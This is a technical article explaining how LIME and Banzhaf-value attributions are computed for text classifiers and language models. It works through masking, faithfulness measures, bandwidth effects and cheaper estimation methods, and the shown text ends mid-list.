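# LIME and Banzhaf attributions for text: how linear surrogates are fitted, where they work and where they fail

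## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the text

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, which is positive if that part pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. LIME and the Banzhaf value are attribution methods that work on text in much the same way. Both make many copies of the text with some words or sentences deleted or blanked out, run the model on each copy, and estimate from the outputs how much each word or sentence contributed. Neither requires access to the model's internals.

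*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which gives more weight to copies close to the original text. The Banzhaf value comes from the theory of voting power and averages the effect of adding one part over all combinations of the others. The better-known Shapley value takes a similar average with different weights. All three methods give each word or sentence a single number, so they can't represent effects that words or sentences have only in combination. The main question about these methods is how much information is lost as a result.

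### Features, masks and the value function

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the one-sentence film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. A sentiment classifier labels it positive. The first step in explaining that label is to split the review into features, the units that a method keeps or removes as a whole. Here the features are the six words. A mask is a choice of which features to keep, written as a string of ones (kept) and zeros (removed). The mask 110111 removes the third word and leaves "Her acting ___ fails to impress", which the classifier labels negative.

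The value function $f(m)$ is the number we read from the model for the mask $m$. For sentiment, Kang and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score the classifier computes before converting scores into probabilities. The logit can be any real number, and a higher one means a more positive review.

Each feature is either kept or removed, so $n$ features allow $2^n$ masks. Six words give 64 masks, few enough to run the model on all of them. Twenty words give about a million and a hundred words about $10^{30}$, and some film reviews have more than a thousand words. So for any text of ordinary length, a method has to run the model on a small sample of masks and infer its outputs for the rest.

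Removing parts of a text also requires choosing whether to delete them or replace them with something else. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), a method for tracing a model's answer back to its source text, deletes them. Kang and colleagues replace them with a placeholder for an unknown word. Either way, the model receives text that nobody would write, and its output may change because the text is odd as well as because information is missing. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, that every attribution method makes assumptions of this sort and that studies should report them along with the weights.

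### Turning a generated answer into a number

Unlike a classifier, which outputs a score, a language model answers a question in words, and those words may change when the mask changes. The usual solution is to run the model once on the full text, store its answer, and then compute the probability the model gives that same answer under each mask.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each token given everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is their sum in logs:

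$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid m) = \sum_{t} \log p(r_t \mid \text{masked text}, \text{question}, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the $t$-th token of the original answer. Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.90 and 0.95 on the full text. Their product is 0.855 and its natural logarithm is −0.16. Now remove the sentence that contains the answer, and suppose the probabilities fall to 0.05 and 0.90. The product is 0.045, the logarithm −3.10, and the removal has cost the answer about 2.9 units.

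Papers score the answer in slightly different ways. Kang and colleagues use the average log-probability per token, which for a fixed answer differs from the sum only by a constant factor. Cohen-Wang and colleagues convert the probability $p$ of the whole answer into $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0-to-1 range of a probability.

The original answer does not have to be correct. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, that sentence should get a high weight, since removing it makes the wrong answer less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this contributive attribution, as opposed to finding sources that support a statement. One weakness of the scoring is that the value function still drops if the model gives the same answer to a masked text in different words.

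### Three sources of test texts, and the features in each

Much of the evidence comes from three kinds of text.

*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which holds 50,000 strongly positive or negative reviews from the film site IMDb. Shorter texts come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013). It contains 11,855 sentences from film reviews, and people rated every phrase in them.

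*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Most of the questions require facts from two articles. The question writers also marked the sentences that determine each answer.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang et al., 2019) contains about 96,000 questions, each of which requires counting, adding, subtracting, sorting or comparing information in a single paragraph. For example, one paragraph recounts the field goals in an American football game, and the question is which kicker kicked the most.

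For sentiment, the usual features are words. Socher and colleagues note that a classifier that ignores word order can do well on longer documents by relying on a few strong words such as "awesome", so it makes sense to ask which words those were. For questions over several articles, sentences are a more natural choice. A fact normally takes a sentence to state, and removing one word often leaves it readable. There are also far fewer sentences than words, which matters because the number of masks doubles with every added feature. Sentences also match the human markings in HotpotQA, which are at the sentence level. Among the question-answering datasets, Kang and colleagues use words only for DROP, which suits questions that can depend on a single number.

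Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention words, sentences, paragraphs and whole documents as possible units, and say that the right one depends on the application. The choice also affects how much a method can miss. If the whole sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" is one feature in a long review, a single weight can capture the combined effect of "never" and "fails". If each word is a separate feature, a linear surrogate has to approximate that effect by adding the words' separate weights.

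### Linear surrogates and interactions

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates the value function of one text. A linear surrogate predicts

$$\hat f(m) = b + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_n m_n$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is kept and 0 if it is removed. The constant $b$ is the prediction for a text with everything removed, and the weight $w_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$: the amount by which the prediction rises when that feature is present, whatever else is present.

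A linear surrogate sometimes describes a model very well. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. They fitted a linear surrogate to only 32 masked copies of the context. Two sentences accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score, and removing both lowered it by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

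An interaction is a departure from this kind of adding up. For two features, with everything else held fixed, it is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

If the effects simply add, the interaction is zero. The order of an interaction is the number of features involved, so a pair has order two and a triple has order three.

Two pieces of text interact positively when their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negatively when it is smaller. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. One article identifies him as Thom Yorke and another gives Yorke's date of birth, so a reader without prior knowledge needs both, and the interaction is positive. If an article stated the date twice, the interaction between the two statements would be negative,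 because the second would add nothing to the first. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses double negatives and answers drawn from several documents as its standard examples of interactions.

The table shows an idealised version of each, with outputs of 0 or 1. The last two rows give the linear surrogate that fits best when all four masks have equal weight.

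| Features kept | Card and PIN | Two keys to one door | "never" and "fails" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Best weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Constant | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first two columns have opposite structures but identical attributions, so someone who sees only the weights cannot tell whether both features were necessary or either one was enough. In the third column the weights are zero, although removing either word reverses the output. Real classifiers are less clear-cut than these examples. In Kang and colleagues' example review, methods with one weight per word mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, so the weights don't show that "fails" without "never" turns the review negative.

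Whether a model "uses interactions" also depends on the scale the value function uses to score its output. Suppose an answer has probability 0.8 with two sentences present, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.2 with neither. The interaction is 0.2 in probabilities but exactly zero in log-probabilities, because each sentence doubles the probability whether or not the other is present.

### Measuring faithfulness

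A surrogate is only worth reading if it predicts the model. Kang and colleagues measure this with $R^2$, the usual measure of fit in regression, which they call faithfulness:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(f(m) - \hat f(m)\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(f(m) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of the value function over all masks. The numerator is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always predicting $\bar f$. Both sums are defined over all $2^n$ masks, but Kang and colleagues draw 10,000 random masks for each text and average the resulting $R^2$ over texts.

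A value of 1 means that the surrogate predicts every output exactly, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. In the table, the best linear surrogates for the card and the keys both reach 0.67, and the one for the double negative scores 0. So a linear explanation of a pure interaction between two features can leave a third of the variation unexplained, or all of it, depending on the interaction's form.

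$R^2$ can also be negative, even for a plausible surrogate. In the two-key example, suppose the surrogate has a constant of 0 and gives each key a weight of 1, its effect when it is the only key. The predictions are right for three of the four masks, but with both keys present the surrogate predicts 2 where the output is 1. This one error lowers $R^2$ to −0.33. A negative score often means that the weights are the wrong size, even if they rank the features sensibly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a less strict measure, which depends only on whether the summed weights put random masks in the right order.

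A mask drawn at random from all $2^n$ keeps about half of the features, so $R^2$ mostly reflects how well a surrogate predicts the model's output on texts with about half their words or sentences missing. A reader probably wants to know about the text as it stands, and perhaps about a few small changes to it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because anyone who could judge its faithfulness by looking at it would already understand the model.

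Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about cases such as a judge who sees a risk prediction for a defendant with a convincing but false explanation of it.

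$R^2$ avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on human opinion, but it is still narrower than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. It measures what they call fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reproduces the model's decisions. Inferring the model's reasoning from fidelity requires assuming that two models with the same outputs reason in the same way. A linear surrogate with a high $R^2$ shows which words the output depends on under masking, but not how the model computes the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, adds that researchers use several proxies for faithfulness, each with its own assumptions, and that their results can differ between tasks and models.

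Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that any explanation that colours words by importance assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. But Jacovi and Goldberg think it is unproductive to look for counterexamples, since any simplification will fail somewhere. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, they suggest that a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

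## How LIME fits a linear model around one text

LIME fits a linear surrogate to masked copies of one text, and copies closer to the original count more in the fit. Ribeiro and colleagues define the surrogate as the model, from a family of simple models, that minimizes the sum of its error near the original input and a penalty for complexity. This general definition leaves open what "near", "simple" and "complexity" mean. For text, they chose linear models and capped the number of words that can have a non-zero weight. The other details depend on the default settings of their Python package, lime. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes what those defaults do.

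### The default algorithm

Take a text with $d$ distinct words. By default, the package goes through these steps:

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick $s$ of the distinct words at random.
3. Delete every occurrence of those words from the text.
4. Run the model on what remains and record the probability of the class in question.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 copies.
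6. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the fewer words it has lost.
7. Fit a linear surrogate to the recorded probabilities by weighted ridge regression.
8. Show the words with the largest coefficients, ten of them unless the user asks for another number.

In "Her acting never fails to impress", $d$ is 6. If the package draws $s = 2$ and removes "never" and "to", the model receives "Her acting fails impress", and the mask is 110101.

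Step 7 looks for the constant $b$ and the word weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \Big( f(m_i) - b - \sum_{j} w_j m_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

where $m_i$ is the mask of copy $i$, $\pi_i$ is its weight from step 6, and $\lambda$ is 1. The first part is the surrogate's squared error, in which a copy with weight 0.5 counts half as much as a copy with weight 1. The second part is the ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero.

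The package fits probabilities, whereas Kang and colleagues use logits for sentiment. The choice of scale affects which interactions appear. If a classifier is very confident, its probability can stay close to 1 when several positive words are removed, so the words look redundant even if each removal lowers the logit by a fixed amount.

### The weight of each copy

The weight depends on the cosine distance $D$ between the copy's mask and the mask of the full text, which is all ones. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. When $s$ of the $d$ words are missing, the cosine works out as $\sqrt{1 - s/d}$, so

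$$D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}, \qquad \pi = \exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Its default is 0.25, which appears as 25 in the package because the code multiplies the distance by 100. If half of the words are missing, $D$ is $1 - 0.707 = 0.293$, and $D^2$ is 0.086. Dividing by $2 \times 0.25^2 = 0.125$ gives 0.69, so the weight is $e^{-0.69} = 0.50$. The table gives the weights for the default bandwidth, a narrower one and a wider one.

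| Share of distinct words removed | Distance $D$ | Weight, $\nu = 0.1$ | Weight, $\nu = 0.25$ | Weight, $\nu = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 75% | 0.50 | under 0.001 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.68 | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.79 |

Mardaoui and Garreau point out that a copy's weight depends only on the share of words missing, not on which words they are. Deleting "her" from the film review barely changes its meaning and deleting "never" reverses it, but both copies get a weight of 0.94. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead averages the overlap in words with a measure of similarity in meaning, so that a copy with a different meaning has less influence.

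### How local the fit is

Drawing the number of deletions first gives LIME many copies that are close to the original. For a text with twenty distinct words, a tenth of the copies lack only one or two. If LIME instead deleted each word with probability one half, about one copy in 5,000 would be that close, and nearly all copies would lack between five and fifteen words.

Even so, LIME's neighbourhood is wide. For a long text with the default bandwidth, copies missing at most a tenth of their words carry only about a fifth of the total weight, while copies missing up to half carry a little over four fifths. Under this weighting, the average copy keeps about 70% of the distinct words. A LIME coefficient therefore describes a word's effect in texts missing nearly a third of their vocabulary, which is fairly different from the effect of deleting only that word from the original.

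It is also quite different from the faithfulness test that Kang and colleagues use, in which the masks keep half of the features on average. A linear surrogate that minimises LIME's weighted error won't in general minimise the error on those masks. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of masked copies among the assumptions behind an attribution, since it determines which neighbourhood counts as local. In LIME, the sampling and the weights together determine that neighbourhood, so reporting the bandwidth alone is not enough.

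The package returns an $R^2$ with each explanation, following a suggestion by Ribeiro and colleagues to show users an estimate of how faithful the explanation is. LIME computes this $R^2$ on the same weighted copies it used to fit the surrogate. It can be higher than an $R^2$ on fresh random masks because the surrogate was fitted to those copies and because distant copies get little weight.

### A coefficient that changes sign

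Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth $\nu$, and they think the default is unsatisfactory in many respects. In one experiment, they explain the same prediction with a range of bandwidths and track the coefficient of the word "came". It is negative when $\nu$ is about 0.1 and positive when $\nu$ is above 0.2. Someone who runs the package with its default of 0.25 will therefore read that "came" supports the prediction, with no sign that a narrower neighbourhood gives the opposite answer. The documentation of eli5, another Python package with its own version of LIME, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can lead to opposite explanations.

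If a model added up a separate effect for each word, the bandwidth would make almost no difference, because the same coefficients would fit every copy. So if a word's coefficient changes sign as the bandwidth changes, and there are enough copies to rule out chance, the word's effect must depend on what else is in the text. For example, suppose a word lowers the output by 0.1 when a certain second word is present and raises it by 0.3 when the second word is missing. With a very narrow bandwidth, nearly all the weight falls on copies that contain the second word, and the first word's coefficient is close to −0.1. With a very wide bandwidth, the second word is missing from about half of the copies, and the coefficient in a long text is close to +0.1. Both numbers are correct averages, but the explanation has no interaction term to show that the word has two different effects.

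The dependence may come from the way Mardaoui and Garreau's classifiers process text. These classifiers receive a score for each word, which is higher if the word is frequent in the text and lower if it is common in other documents. The scores are then rescaled so that their squares sum to one, so deleting one word changes the scores of all the others. Language models don't rescale word scores this way, so the experiment proves that a sign change can happen with LIME but doesn't measure how often one happens with language models.

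### Penalties and the choice of words to show

With the default settings, the ridge penalty hardly matters. Mardaoui and Garreau set $\lambda$ to zero in their analysis because the error term grows with the number of copies (5,000 by default), while the penalty grows with the number of distinct words (a few dozen in their texts). The penalty becomes noticeable with fewer copies. By a rough calculation for a long text with the default bandwidth, a penalty of 1 shrinks a typical word's weight by about 0.2% with 5,000 copies and about 10% with 100.

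The 2016 paper uses a lasso instead, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights rather than their squares and sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues use it only to choose $K$ words, then refit those words by ordinary least squares, a procedure they call K-LASSO. The package offers this as an option, but its default rule depends on how many words the user wants to see. For six or fewer, it adds one word at a time. The description in the R version of lime adds that the rule judges the candidates at each step by the quality of a ridge regression. For more than six words, including the default of ten, the package fits all the words at once and keeps those with the largest weights.

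The choice of words affects their weights, because the package fits the surrogate again with only the chosen words. In LIME's samples, words tend to be present or absent together, since some copies have lost few words and others have lost most. Before weighting, two given words of a long text are both present in about a third of the copies, compared with a quarter if a separate coin toss decided whether to keep each word. Copies that contain a chosen word therefore tend to contain more of the other words too, so the chosen word's weight absorbs part of the effect of the words left out of the surrogate.

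As an extreme example, suppose a text has 100 distinct words and each adds exactly 0.01 to the output. A fit with all 100 words gives each one its correct weight of 0.01. If the package keeps ten of them and fits again with the default bandwidth, each of the ten gets a weight of about 0.07. Together they appear to account for almost three quarters of the output, when they really account for a tenth. The effect should be much smaller in a real review, where some of the dropped words push the output up and others push it down. Adding interaction terms would not repair the explanation, because the example model has no interactions, but keeping all the words would. Mardaoui and Garreau leave the selection step out of their analysis, so their results about the coefficients apply to a fit with every word.

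### One weight for all occurrences of a word

By default, the package treats a text as a bag of words, ignoring word order and giving each distinct word one coefficient. If "good" appears ten times, LIME deletes all ten or none. The distance counts deleting all ten as one deletion, so a copy missing forty occurrences of "the" can get the same weight as a copy missing one adjective.

Giving each distinct word one coefficient makes sense for the classifiers that Mardaoui and Garreau study, which use only how often each word occurs. It suits a language model less well. In "The acting is good but the ending is not good", the first "good" is praise and the second is part of a complaint, but both share a coefficient. The LIME package has a setting that gives every position its own coefficient, and its documentation recommends this for classifiers that use word order. With this setting, the package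 replaces each removed word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it, so the other words keep their positions.

LIME splits the text at every character that isn't a letter, a digit or an underscore, so "didn't" becomes two features, "didn" and "t", which LIME can delete separately. Punctuation never becomes a feature. Whatever the settings, LIME only removes words and never rearranges them, so its explanations can't express how a model reacts to the order of the sentences. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the same problem with a model that labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, which can't be explained by which patches of the photograph are present.

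### Different programs with the same name

The formula in the 2016 paper has no factor of 2 in front of the squared bandwidth. With the same bandwidth of 0.25, a copy with half of its words would have a weight of 0.25 under that formula, where the package's default gives 0.50. Other programs depart further from the package:

- eli5 also generates 5,000 copies by default, but its surrogate is a logistic regression with a penalty that combines ridge and lasso.
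- Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, generates 100 copies by default and removes each feature with probability 0.5. For a text of a hundred words, this produces practically no copies close to the original.
- ferret, which runs several explanation methods on language models, calls the original package but treats each token of the model as a separate feature and keeps all of them, so nothing is lost in a selection step.
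- DIANNA also builds on the original package. It gives each position its own coefficient by default and accepts the model's own tokenizer, including that tokenizer's mask token.

Some language models are trained with a mask token in place of hidden words, so it's a more natural replacement for them than "UNKWORDZ". Research papers that compare explanation methods also often depart from the package, using a lasso fit or, like Kang and colleagues, a placeholder for missing words. A poor score for "LIME" in a comparison may therefore reflect the limits of linear surrogates, the number of copies, the replacement for missing words or the selection step, and readers need the settings to tell which. Experiments are needed to show which replacement works best and how much explanations vary between runs.

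### The cost of querying a large model

Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) report that explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, with 5,000 copies. Explanations are more expensive for a large language model behind a paid interface. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, consider a user who wants to explain the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 examples. At 1,000 copies per explanation, this takes 50,000 queries and costs more than 100 dollars. The package's default of 5,000 copies would cost five times as much.

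Liu and colleagues propose running the masked copies through a small model and using the resulting explanation for the large one. This works only if the two models respond to masking in similar ways, so they add two checks. Before using a small model for a task, they take up to 50 inputs on which both models give the same answer and compute explanations from each model. The small model passes if its explanations are at least 90% as faithful to the large model as the large model's own explanations, at a confidence level of 95%. For every new input, they also check that both models give the same answer to the full text. If the answers differ, they run all the masked copies through the large model.

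They tested this with LIME and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values through a similar regression, and reported an average saving of 90.5% for GPT-4o. With the best paid-for small model, LIME's cost fell by a factor of about ten on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but only about five on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Even a small model that costs nothing to run would have saved only about 82% on MMLU, because the checks and the inputs on which the models disagree still require GPT-4o.

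They also report that the cheaper explanations reach over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations. Fidelity here is accuracy, the share of masked copies for which the linear surrogate correctly predicts the large model's output. On the Stanford sentences, LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, predicted GPT-4o's output with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 91.7% for explanations from GPT-4o itself. On the longer reviews of the Large Movie Review Dataset, the figures were 70.9% and 78.4%. High accuracy is also easier to achieve than a high $R^2$. If most masked copies keep the original label, a surrogate that always predicts that label will be accurate without measuring the effect of any individual word.

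In a more encouraging practical test, Liu and colleagues added harmful examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative attribution. On the Stanford data, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with attributions from a small model and to 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, compared with 87.1% when examples were removed at random. The small model's attributions were therefore about as useful as GPT-4o's for finding bad examples in a prompt. It is harder to be sure that they explain a single prediction. The first check concerns the average over a task, and the second only shows that the two models agree on the full text, which they could do because of different words. Liu and colleagues also expect small models to be less reliable substitutes on tasks that demand very strong reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic.

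In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) call the large model, GPT-4o mini, only once, to answer the question. They then use an open model, Qwen-8B, to measure how much the probability of that answer changes under each mask. They also replace LIME's distance with one based on Qwen-8B's internal representations of the words and their positions. The final attributions are absolute values scaled to sum to one, so they rank the features but don't show whether a feature made the answer more or less likely.

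The first test of RoPE-LIME used 50 MMLU questions, with the five most influential words in each marked by hand. It compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, an earlier variant of LIME in which the large model writes a new answer for every masked question. Both methods used 60 masked copies. RoPE-LIME, which needs less computation, had an average F1 score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for gSMILE. This score combines the share of marked words that a method finds with the share of its choices that are marked. The probability that a marked word ranked above an unmarked one was 0.43 for gSMILE and 0.56 for RoPE-LIME, only a little better than the 0.5 expected from random ranking.

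The second test used questions from HotpotQA, with sentences as features and the human-marked supporting sentences as the correct answer. Picov and Goru compared their way of choosing masks with leave-one-out, which removes one sentence at a time. On questions with nine to eleven sentences, their method had an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for leave-one-out. But for each group of questions, they report the best of several settings, chosen using those same questions. Their method also made more queries. For eleven sentences, its formula gives about 21 masked copies (using natural logarithms), while leave-one-out needs eleven.

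Neither test compares the attributions with the behaviour of GPT-4o mini, the model that produced the answers. Agreement with human markings is evidence only of plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Qwen-8B could match the markings perfectly while GPT-4o mini relied on something else, such as facts it had memorised in training. Liu and colleagues' checks are designed to catch such a mismatch, which requires querying the expensive model.

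## How Banzhaf attributions are computed and fitted

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf published *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, an article about councils whose members cast different numbers of votes. He measured a member's power by counting the combinations of other members in which that member's support decides the result. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 51. Each member faces four combinations of the other two, counting the empty one. The member with 50 votes is decisive in three of them. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote are decisive in one each, so they have equal power.

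### The Banzhaf and Shapley formulas

To explain a text, we replace the members with features and the result of the vote with the value function. The Banzhaf value of feature $i$ is

$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \big[ f(S \text{ and } i) - f(S) \big]$$

where $S$ runs over all $2^{n-1}$ subsets of the other features, and $f(S)$ is the output when the text keeps only the features in $S$. Every subset appears once with the feature and once without it. The formula is therefore the mean output over all masks that keep the feature, minus the mean output over all masks that remove it.

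The Shapley value averages the same differences with other weights:

$$\text{Shapley}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ f(S \text{ and } i) - f(S) \big]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of that size, so dividing by it gives each size the same total weight. In a text of 21 words, each word has 20 others, and the subsets of the others come in 21 sizes. The Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/21, or about 5%. The Banzhaf value gives about 18% to subsets of exactly ten words and about one millionth to the full set of twenty. What happens when a word is missing from an otherwise complete text therefore matters to the Shapley value and almost disappears from the Banzhaf value.

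Only the Shapley value has all four properties listed in *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022). The Banzhaf value has three of them. A feature that always adds the same amount to the output gets that amount as its value, interchangeable features get equal values, and a feature's value for the sum of two outputs is the sum of its values for each output. The Banzhaf value lacks the fourth property, which is that the values sum to the change in output between the empty text and the full text. Wang and Jia consider this property inessential for many uses because people often need only a ranking.

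Banzhaf values don't necessarily sum to the total change in output, which affects how we should read them. Suppose ten sentences each state the answer to a question, and the output is 1 if at least one of them remains and 0 otherwise. A sentence changes the output only when the other nine are missing, which is true of one of the 512 subsets of those nine. Each sentence therefore has a Banzhaf value of about 0.002, and the ten values sum to about 0.02, although removing all ten sentences lowers the output by 1. Each sentence's Shapley value is 0.1. The Banzhaf values would be the same if the output were 1 only when all ten sentences remained. Low Banzhaf values throughout a text therefore don't prove that the text had little effect.

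### A worked example

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of the phrase "not truly good". It outputs 2 for "good", 3 for "truly good", −2 for "not good" and 0 for the whole phrase. It also outputs 0 whenever "good" is missing. The table shows how much each word changes the output in each of its four possible contexts.

| Word added | To nothing | To one other word | To the remaining word | To both | Banzhaf | Shapley |
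| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| good | 2 | 3 (with "truly") | −2 (with "not") | 0 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| truly | 0 | 1 (with "good") | 0 (with "not") | 2 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| not | 0 | −4 (with "good") | 0 (with "truly") | −3 | −1.75 | −1.67 |

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of the four changes. For "not", that is $(0 - 4 + 0 - 3)/4 = -1.75$. The Shapley value instead weights them by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives $-4/6 - 3/3 = -1.67$ for "not". The Shapley values sum to 0, the difference between the outputs for the full phrase and for no words, while the Banzhaf values sum to −0.25.

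Both methods give "good" and "truly" the same attribution, although the two words affect the output differently. "Good" raises the output by itself, while "truly" has an effect only when "good" is present. In that case, "truly" strengthens "good" if "not" is absent and weakens the negation if "not" is present.

### Why the Banzhaf values are the best linear fit

The Banzhaf values are also the weights of the linear surrogate with the smallest squared error when all masks count equally. To see why, replace each $m_i$ with $z_i = m_i - \tfrac12$, which is +½ if the feature is present and −½ if it is missing. This changes the surrogate's constant but not its weights.

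Half of all masks keep any given feature, so $z_i$ averages zero. For two different features, the product $z_i z_j$ is +¼ on half of the masks and −¼ on the other half, so it averages zero too. In other words, the features are uncorrelated, and least squares can find each weight as if no other feature existed:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{average of } z_i f}{\text{average of } z_i^2} = \frac{\tfrac14 (\text{mean output with } i) - \tfrac14 (\text{mean output without } i)}{\tfrac14}$$

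The quarters cancel and leave the Banzhaf value.

This link goes back at least to Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman's 1992 work. In *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024), Liu, Witter and colleagues credit them with a regression for functions whose output is 0 or 1 and never falls when a feature is added, and prove the result above for any value function. Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients to derive a more general version that also covers surrogates with interactions.

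For "not truly good", the best surrogate has a constant of 0.5 and the three Banzhaf weights.

| Words kept | Model's output | Surrogate's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| truly | 0 | 1.25 |
| not | 0 | −1.25 |
| not truly | 0 | −0.50 |
| good | 2 | 1.25 |
| truly good | 3 | 2.00 |
| not good | −2 | −0.50 |
| not truly good | 0 | 0.25 |

The squared errors sum to 7.5, and the squared differences between the outputs and their average sum to 15.9, so $R^2$ is about 0.53. No other choice of three weights and a constant gives a higher $R^2$. The surrogate is wrong on all eight masks, including the full phrase, which is the one we wanted to explain. A surrogate with the Shapley values and a constant of 0 is exactly right when all the words are present and when none are, but its $R^2$ over all eight masks is lower, at 0.45.

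The usual faithfulness test samples masks uniformly, the same distribution that defines the Banzhaf value. A Banzhaf surrogate with accurate weights therefore gets the highest $R^2$ possible for a linear surrogate on that test. If the score is still low, the unexplained variance comes from interactions between words, which no set of word weights can capture.

The Banzhaf fit also avoids the inflated weights that LIME can produce when it refits with only some of the words. Uniform masks include each word independently of the others, so the features are uncorrelated, and a fit with only some of the words gives them the same weights as a fit with all of them, apart from sampling error.

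### Estimating the values from a sample of masks

For texts of ordinary length we need a sample of masks, and there are three common ways to use one.

Simple Monte Carlo estimates Banzhaf values one feature at a time. It draws many random subsets of the other features, runs the model on each subset with and without the feature, and averages the differences in output. Each pair of runs informs the estimate for only one feature, so a text with 100 words needs 100 separate sets of pairs.

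Maximum sample reuse (MSR), which Wang and Jia introduced, draws one set of masks for all features. For each feature, it takes the mean output over the masks that keep the feature and subtracts the mean output over the masks that remove it. Every run of the model therefore helps estimate every feature's value. For outputs between 0 and 1, Wang and Jia prove that the number of runs needed to get all $n$ values within a given error grows like $\log n$. Their corresponding bound for simple Monte Carlo grows like $n \log n$.

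They also show that the Shapley value cannot have an estimator of this form, whatever distribution the masks come from. A plain difference between two means works only if the other features have the same distribution in the masks that include the word as in those that omit it. Shapley weights require masks of all sizes, so masks that include the word tend to include more of the other words too.

The third option, regression, also uses every run for every feature, but fits all the weights together. Kang and colleagues compute their Banzhaf values this way, using ridge regression on uniformly drawn masks. They choose the penalty by cross-validation, testing each candidate on masks left out of the fit. Under uniform masks, the penalty shrinks all weights by roughly the same proportion, so it affects their sizes more than their order. ContextCite, which traces answers to source sentences, fits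 a similar regression with a lasso penalty.

Kernel Banzhaf is a regression with one refinement. Liu, Witter and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Draw a mask uniformly from all masks.
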